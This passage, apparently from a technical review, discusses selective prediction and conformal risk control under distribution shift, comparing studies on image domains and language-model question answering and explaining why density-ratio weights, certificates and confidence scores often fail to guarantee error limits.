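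Much of that size comes from the classifier, which mislabels 71.3% of infographics. A selective classifier that is right on the other 28.7%, and must get at least 90% of its answers right, could answer at most 28.7/0.9 = 32% of infographics, even with a score that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. On sketches, where the classifier mislabels 37.2%, the limit is about 70%, and correcting for shift can't raise either limit.

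The crude-bound baseline, which gives every error the maximum weight, returned all 345 classes for clip art and infographics and all 1,000 for both ImageNet targets. Rejection sampling with the domain classifier's raw weights kept average miscoverage below 10% on DomainNet but also returned all 1,000 classes on ImageNet. At δ = 0.00001, a binomial test needs at least 110 accepted examples to certify a 10% limit, even if it finds no errors, and with 20,000 labelled images, a single estimated weight above about 180 leaves fewer than 110 on average. Weighted conformal prediction averaged 11.6% miscoverage on sketches, 11.3% on paintings and 11.4% on infographics. Its guarantee applies to average miscoverage, so these results suggest errors in the estimated weights or in the covariate-shift assumption.

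The ImageNet tests fit the theory less closely than the DomainNet tests, because heavily corrupted images do not occur in the clean source and the density ratio of the raw images therefore has no finite bound. Park and colleagues relied on domain adaptation, which trains the network on unlabelled target images so that its internal features look similar in both domains. On the adversarial images, this lowered the classifier's error from 99.97% to 28.05%, and the prediction sets then met the limit without any weights. That test therefore shows that the correction did not harm validity, but not that it was necessary.

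The 100 trials also provide little information about the failure probability. Even if no trial exceeds the limit, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, thousands of times the stated δ.

### Why two studies of the same images disagree

Almeida and colleagues repeated the DomainNet experiment with the same network, a 10% miscoverage limit and δ = 0.05. They estimated the weights by kernel mean matching on the network's class scores and did not account for errors in those estimates. The limit held for only two of the six targets, photographs and doodles, where the uncorrected sets had already met it. Weighting brought the miscoverage closer to 10% in the other four and made the sets for doodles less conservative. Direct weighting gave smaller sets than rejection sampling, but with larger violations of the limit.

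Almeida and colleagues conclude that covariate shift does not hold in this experiment. The failure probably comes from the reduced representation rather than the images themselves. Every target domain is also part of the source, so an image that is recognisably an infographic has the same distribution of labels in both. Infographics make up 8.8% of the calibration images. Weights computed from the full images would therefore be about 11.3 for each infographic and 0 for every other image, and the method would calibrate only on labelled infographics. The class scores used instead do not always reveal the domain, so a photograph and an infographic with the same scores receive the same weight, although the network is more likely to be wrong about the infographic.

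The results of Park and colleagues show signs of the same problem. With 50,000 labelled images and no shift, the binomial test at δ = 0.00001 accepts a sample error of up to 9.4%, which matches the first row of the table. With ten equal bins, no bin can have a weight much above 10, so rejection sampling keeps at least about 5,000 images, and the test then accepts a sample error of up to 8.2%. If the point weights were right, the average miscoverage under any of these shifts should lie between about 8.2% and 9.4%. It was 10.7% on infographics, 10.5% on sketches and 10.3% on paintings, so the weighted source labels gave too low an estimate of the miscoverage.

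The bins explain part of this gap. Each bin holds a tenth of the source images, but only 8.8% of the source images are infographics. Even if the domain classifier recognised every infographic, at least 12% of the top bin would be other images, which the network labels more reliably. If the sets miss 1% of those, a sample error of 8.2% in that bin corresponds to about 9.2% on infographics. The rest of the gap would have to come from images that the domain classifier puts in the wrong bin.

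This bias doesn't show because the weight intervals are wide. With 50,000 images from each domain, a bin whose true weight is 1 gets an interval from about 0.86 to 1.17. The worst-case weights then raise a sample error of 7.1% to 9.4%. This accounts for the 7.0% in the first row of the table and leaves more than two points of slack. The intervals are meant to cover random error in counting images per bin, but on infographics they happened to cover a systematic error as well.

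The small δ also widens the gap between the accepted sample error and the 10% limit. With 5,000 images, the test accepts a sample error of up to 8.2% at δ = 0.00001 but up to 9.3% at δ = 0.05. Park and colleagues report the average miscoverage over trials, while Almeida and colleagues report the 95th percentile, which should be close to 10% when a method uses its full error allowance. A one-point bias can therefore go unnoticed in Park and colleagues' results but push Almeida and colleagues' results over the limit.

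Interval width cannot be the whole explanation, because rejection sampling with the domain classifier's raw weights uses no intervals and still averaged 8.5% on infographics. A few large weights may be the reason, since they shrink the accepted sample and make the test stricter. The studies also differ in their baselines and in how they estimate weights. Without correction, miscoverage on infographics stays below 25% in the plots of Almeida and colleagues, compared with 36.3% for Park and colleagues. Only a rerun that changes one component at a time could show how much each contributes.

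The slack from the intervals also shrinks as the sample grows. With ten times as many images from each domain, the same calculation gives an average miscoverage of about 8.8% without shift, instead of 7.0%. The bias from mixing infographics with other images would stay the same, because more data do not change the mix within each bin, so a method that stayed within its limit on 50,000 images could exceed it on 500,000.

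## Tests on question answering and language models

The covariate shift assumption is easy to justify for a language model but hard to use. Let the input x contain everything the model receives: its instructions, any retrieved passages and the question. If the model and its sampling settings are fixed, each possible answer to x has the same probability in both domains. If the grading rule is unchanged, the probability of error η(x) is also the same in both.

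The covariate shift assumption fails when something that affects correctness changes but is missing from x. If x is only the question, the chance of a correct answer to the same question can change when the operator updates the documents the system searches or the instructions it follows. It can also change when the facts do, for example when a league has a new champion. Grading can differ between datasets too. Many benchmarks compare the model's answer with a phrase that an annotator marked in a passage. If annotators mark longer phrases in one dataset than in the other, the same answer can pass in one and fail in the other.

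An operator can often fix these cases by adding the missing part to x, but the source may then contain no inputs like those in the target. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case in *SHIFT-JEV* by giving a language model multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, so every answer was wrong. If x is only the question, the error probability η(x) rises to 1. If x also includes the options, η(x) is unchanged, but the density ratio is infinite when every list of options in the source contains the right answer.

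### Why weights are hard to compute for text

SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, takes its passages from Wikipedia, and NewsQA takes its from CNN articles. SQuAD contains no CNN articles, so with SQuAD as the source and NewsQA as the target, the density ratio of the full inputs is infinite on every NewsQA question. The weights must therefore be computed from a shorter representation, such as the model's confidence score or an embedding (a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of a text). As in the image experiments, inputs with the same representation must then have the same error rate in both domains. An embedding that mostly records the topic may place a question about a name next to one that requires a calculation from the same passage. If the model makes more errors on calculations and the target has more of them, the error rate near that embedding is higher in the target.

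Even on embeddings, the ratio is hard to estimate and often varies widely between examples. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider estimating it on raw prompts infeasible, and note that common sentence embeddings still have 384, 768 or 1,024 dimensions. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the target mean differs from the source mean by 0.1 in every coordinate, which is hard to notice in any single one. The mean squared weight is then e^(768 × 0.01) ≈ 2,165, so 100,000 labelled source examples have an effective sample size of about 46. With a difference of 0.05, the mean squared weight is only 6.8. Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, which reduces the effect, but many small differences can still add up to extreme weights.

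A confidence score is a single number, so its density ratio is much easier to estimate than that of the full input, but the same score can correspond to a higher error rate in the target domain. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) addressed this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* by training a second model, called a calibrator, to predict which answers would be wrong. At the same accuracy, the system answered more questions with the calibrator than with a threshold on the model's own probabilities. The method does not guarantee an error rate in a new domain.

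### The SQuAD to NewsQA audit

Liu and colleagues tried to provide such a guarantee with their certificate for weights that are constant on preset cells. They used SQuAD as the labelled source and NewsQA as the target. The system had to find the answer in the passage, and an answer counted as right if its word-overlap F1 score against a reference answer was at least 0.5. Before examining any data, they chose a risk limit of 10%, a coverage floor of 60% and a failure probability of 5%.

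The researchers first ran Llama-3-8B, a substitute for the unavailable model in their original plan, and then the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The confidence scores came from standard uncertainty measures. Both runs used the same 4,212 evaluation questions, so the second is not an independent test. The researchers read the evaluation labels once, at the end, and a safeguard logged every access to them.

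No threshold passed the risk test in any of the 1,000 resamples for each model, so none was certified. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Liu and colleagues repeated the calibration with 8, 16 and 32 cells, with ratio bounds of 5, 10 and 20, and with two slight shifts in the preset configuration. In all 11 variants, 15 of the 64 thresholds passed the coverage test and none passed the risk test. The outcome therefore did not depend on these settings, but this does not validate the assumption that weights are constant within cells.

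Liu and colleagues then used the evaluation labels to estimate the frontier, the largest coverage possible within the risk limit.

| Model | Risk limit | Estimated frontier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 5.0% | 3.5% to 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 20.9% | 16.0% to 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20% | 52.5% | 46.4% to 59.7% |

They also tried limits of 5% and 15%. At every limit, each model's interval lay entirely below the 60% floor, though only just for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20%. If these estimates are right, more data would not have made a certificate possible.

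The refusals avoided wrong approvals like those the plug-in rule made. With Llama-3-8B, the rule approved a threshold in 99.9% of resamples, and every approval was wrong, with an average selective risk of 27.8%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it approved a threshold in only one of 1,000 resamples. At that threshold, the model answered 61.4% of the questions and got 21.9% of its answers wrong.

The refusals alone are weak evidence that the requirements were out of reach. In the simulations, the same certificate refused almost every problem that could be certified with the true weights. In the audit, a threshold that answered about a fifth of the NewsQA questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have met the 10% limit. If the list of 64 thresholds included ones that strict, the certificate would have refused even without a coverage floor. The frontier estimates, which required target labels, are stronger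 evidence.

A more capable model or looser requirements would help, but the audit figures suggest that a better confidence score might also be enough. At the one threshold that the plug-in rule approved, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 48% of all questions correctly. Meeting the 10% limit at 60% coverage requires right answers to 54%. If the model would have been right on at least 16% of the questions it refused, a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have met both requirements. Perfect ranking of only the questions it answered would have allowed 48/0.9 = 53% coverage, compared with an estimated frontier of 20.9% under the actual score.

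### Prediction sets and online updates with prompt weights

Lin and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty with text by giving a weaker guarantee, a bound on miscoverage averaged over target questions. They estimate the density ratio by training a domain classifier on sentence embeddings of the prompts. They then apply weighted conformal prediction, except that they replace the new prompt's own weight with a constant λ, by default the largest weight in the calibration data.

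Suppose 200 labelled prompts have a total weight of 200 and the largest weight is 8. A new prompt with weight 50 would make up 50/250 = 20% of the new total. Because this exceeds a 10% limit on miscoverage, weighted conformal prediction would return every possible answer. Replacing the new prompt's weight with λ = 8 reduces its share to 8/208 = 3.8%, so the set can exclude some answers. The threshold is then the same for every new prompt, so the system computes it only once.

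The original proof no longer applies, because it uses the new prompt's true weight. Lin and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds on set validity for their version if λ is at least as large as the largest calibration weight. Without shift, their method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, its sets contained the right answer more reliably than ordinary conformal sets, especially when the calibration and test subjects differed greatly. The method never abstains, so it loses no coverage in the sense used here.

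Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, study a stream of prompts in which the system learns how bad each response was after it has acted. Before each response, the method sets a threshold from the risk scores of past prompts, and a violation occurs when the new risk score exceeds it. A high threshold can trigger an action such as abstaining or asking for review. The method gives more weight to past prompts with similar embeddings and relies on the most recent prompts when the current one is unlike anything before. After each step it also adjusts its level:

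$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where err_t is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.02, a violation lowers the level by 0.018 and a step without one raises it by 0.002. These changes balance when one step in ten is a violation.

Opoku and Banahene prove that, after T steps, the share of violations differs from α by at most (max{α, 1−α} + γ)/(Tγ). In the example, that is 0.92 percentage points after 5,000 steps. The bound holds for any sequence of prompts and any weights, so it does not rely on the covariate shift assumption. However, it requires feedback on every prompt, including those on which the system abstains, and it limits the share of violations among all prompts, not the share of errors among answers. A useless rule could also satisfy it, such as one that set an infinite threshold on nine steps out of ten and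 an impossibly low one on the tenth.

Good weights can therefore only help with individual prompts or short periods. For a fixed level, Opoku and Banahene prove that the chance of a violation on the current prompt is at most α plus a penalty. The penalty is twice the weighted average distance between the risk distributions of the past prompts and that of the current one. The operator cannot compute the penalty, because the method does not estimate how quickly risk changes with the embedding.

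In experiments with PromptShift-CRC, similarity weights added little. The experiments used MMLU and TruthfulQA questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and RealToxicityPrompts with text from GPT-2. Every online method reached the long-run target. After a shift, PromptShift-CRC's violation rate was within 0.55 percentage points of the rate for a method that weights a recent window equally, when both had equally tight thresholds. DtACI, an existing method that combines several step sizes, did as well or better in most settings. The main advantage of the similarity weights was that the operator did not have to choose a window length.

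Another baseline estimated density ratios from the stream with a logistic regression, refitted every 25 steps, that separated recent prompts from older ones. It simplifies the method of Hu and colleagues (2026), who estimate density ratios online to control hallucination under covariate shift.

### Certified thresholds without weights

Saeed and colleagues bound selective risk directly, without a density ratio. Their system takes the probability that a language model assigns to each numbered option, and a logistic regression combines several signals into one risk score. The signals include the entropy of these probabilities, the margin between the top two options and, for the smaller model, whether the choice changes when the options are reordered. They use half of each calibration set to fit the score and propose thresholds, and the other half to certify the thresholds by fixed-sequence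 testing with the Clopper–Pearson bound, at a 10% risk limit and δ = 0.1.

Saeed and colleagues certify a separate threshold for each known domain and assign each input to the domain whose reference embeddings are closest. An input far from all of them gets the stricter of two thresholds certified on other data. The guarantee applies within a known domain, as long as its calibration and test data are exchangeable. They prove no guarantee for a shift without labels, but once a labelled batch arrives from a new domain, they certify a threshold for it too.

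On the shifted tests, the learned score with its certified threshold exceeded the 10% limit on selective risk in 3 to 5 of 27 combinations of test set and random seed. If the guarantee had held in each combination, δ = 0.1 would have allowed at most about 2.7 violations on average. A conformal method that answered only when its prediction set contained one option exceeded the limit in 9 to 14 combinations, which shows that a bound on miscoverage does not limit selective risk. Routing inputs by their distance from known domains changed little.

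When only the frequencies of the correct labels changed, detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed the change, while a test on the frequencies of the predicted labels caught 95% to 99% of such shifts. These shifts can violate the covariate shift assumption, because the same ambiguous text may belong to one category more often in the target than in the source, which changes the error rate on that text.

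Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examines whether a risk limit is attainable before testing any threshold. The calculation that capped coverage at 32% for infographics also works for any loss between 0 and 1. If μ is the average loss without abstention, a system that meets the limit α can answer at most a fraction p of inputs, where

$$p\le\frac{1-\mu}{1-\alpha}.$$

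Only a score that ranks losses perfectly can reach this ceiling. The table shows the ceiling for a 10% limit, with the loss averaged over five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Task | Average loss | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON-Extract | Structured data extraction | 3.3% | 100% |
| MMLU-Humanities | Multiple choice | 33.3% | 74% |
| CoNLL-2003 | Finding names in text | 35.6% | 72% |
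| TriviaQA | Question answering | 44.1% | 62% |
| WNUT-17 | Finding names in text | 48.0% | 58% |
| MMLU-STEM | Multiple choice | 51.6% | 54% |
| Few-NERD | Finding names in text | 54.0% | 51% |
| NQ Open | Question answering | 80.4% | 22% |

Actual certificates fell far short of these ceilings. Kotte tested 716 configurations of model, dataset, score and limit without shift. At strict limits, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them, an empirical Bernstein bound 72 and a betting test 80. Almost none of the certificates at the 10% limit were for name-finding, question-answering or multiple-choice tasks. A tighter test therefore helps, but it cannot make up for a model whose average loss is well above the limit.

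Thresholds that Kotte calibrated on one dataset and used on another broke the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers where the average loss exceeded it. An online rule, which adjusts the threshold after each loss, also failed in those 14 at all seven step sizes. It may have failed because its published form lowers the threshold when losses exceed the limit. The system answers when its confidence is above the threshold, so a run of errors makes it answer more often. If the experiments used the rule in this form, they are weak evidence about online adjustment in general. Even with the direction reversed, the rule would control only marginal risk, the average loss with refusals counted as zero.

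Kotte also tested a monitor that receives the true loss on every input, answered or not. It certified none of the 16 transfers, but on streams where the limit was attainable, it answered 65% to 97% of inputs.

### How the confidence score limits coverage

Kotte's ceiling depends on the model's accuracy, and the gap between the ceiling and the coverage an operator gets depends largely on how well the score ranks answers. Heng and Soh derive the best possible ranking from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. The best score is their ratio, or any increasing function of it. By Bayes' theorem,

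$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}=\frac{1-\eta(x)}{\eta(x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

The second factor is the same for every input, so the best score ranks inputs by their chance of error η(x). Under covariate shift, η(x) is the same in both domains, so the ideal ranking stays the same and only the threshold has to change. A real score estimates this ranking from source data and can be poor on inputs that are rare in that data.

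The largest class probability is an optimal score if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match its accuracy. If it also gives almost all its probability to two classes, the gap between the two largest raw outputs is optimal too. Neural networks are often badly calibrated, so Heng and Soh also propose two scores that compare an input's distance to training examples that the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong. One is optimal if the network's features follow normal distributions, and the other approaches optimality as the number of examples grows. They also add distance scores to scores based on the raw outputs.

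Heng and Soh's methods consistently ranked answers better than existing scores in their image and language experiments. They define covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the frequencies of the labels unchanged, such as a move from photographs to paintings. Under that definition, the chance of error on a given input may change, whereas density-ratio weights assume it stays the same. Their results therefore show how well rankings hold up in new domains but don't test that assumption. Their scores carry no risk guarantee, but an operator can use one with any certified threshold if the score was built without the calibration labels.

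Saeed and colleagues compared two confidence scores under shift, using the same certification procedure. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 5 to 15 of the 27 tests with the largest option probability, and in 3 to 5 with their learned score. They left distance from known data out of the learned score because a model trained on two example shifts had learned that answers to unfamiliar inputs are likely to be wrong. That pattern held for some new domains but failed for others, including easy questions in an unfamiliar format and familiar-looking questions answered wrongly with high confidence.

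Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that confident errors also limit entropy scores. One common score, semantic entropy, is computed by sampling several answers to a question, grouping them by meaning and taking the entropy of the groups. It is zero if all the samples agree. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA, many questions had a semantic entropy near zero, and the model answered some of them correctly and others incorrectly.

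No threshold can separate answers that share a score. Suppose 40% of answers have zero entropy and 18% of those are wrong. Even the strictest usable threshold accepts all of them, and looser thresholds add answers that are usually riskier. A system limited to a 10% error rate must then abstain on everything, however many labels it has. Phillips and colleagues found a similar problem with Ministral-8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where the error rate with entropy scores alone stayed above 15% unless the system answered almost nothing. They tuned their thresholds without a guarantee, and the error rate on new questions remained well above strict targets.

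They reduced the problem by adding a correctness probe, a logistic regression that predicts from the model's internal representation of the question whether its answer will be right. Across four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets, combining the probe with semantic entropy generally gave fewer errors at the same coverage and brought the actual error rate closer to the target. On TriviaQA with Llama, semantic entropy had an 88.4% chance of ranking a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, compared with 81.3% for the probe. With Qwen, the probe did better, at 88.8% compared with 84.4% for semantic entropy. On the hardest question set, where the probe was harder to calibrate, the combination did not reliably improve on semantic entropy alone.

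Kotte also combined several scores by logistic regression but found only slight improvements in ranking and no additional certificates. The scores came from the model's output probabilities and the agreement between its samples, and they can all miss the same confident errors. Phillips and colleagues' probe instead learns from labelled answers, as did the calibrator that Kamath and colleagues used for question answering in 2020. Phillips and colleagues did not test whether the probe keeps its advantage in a domain without labels.
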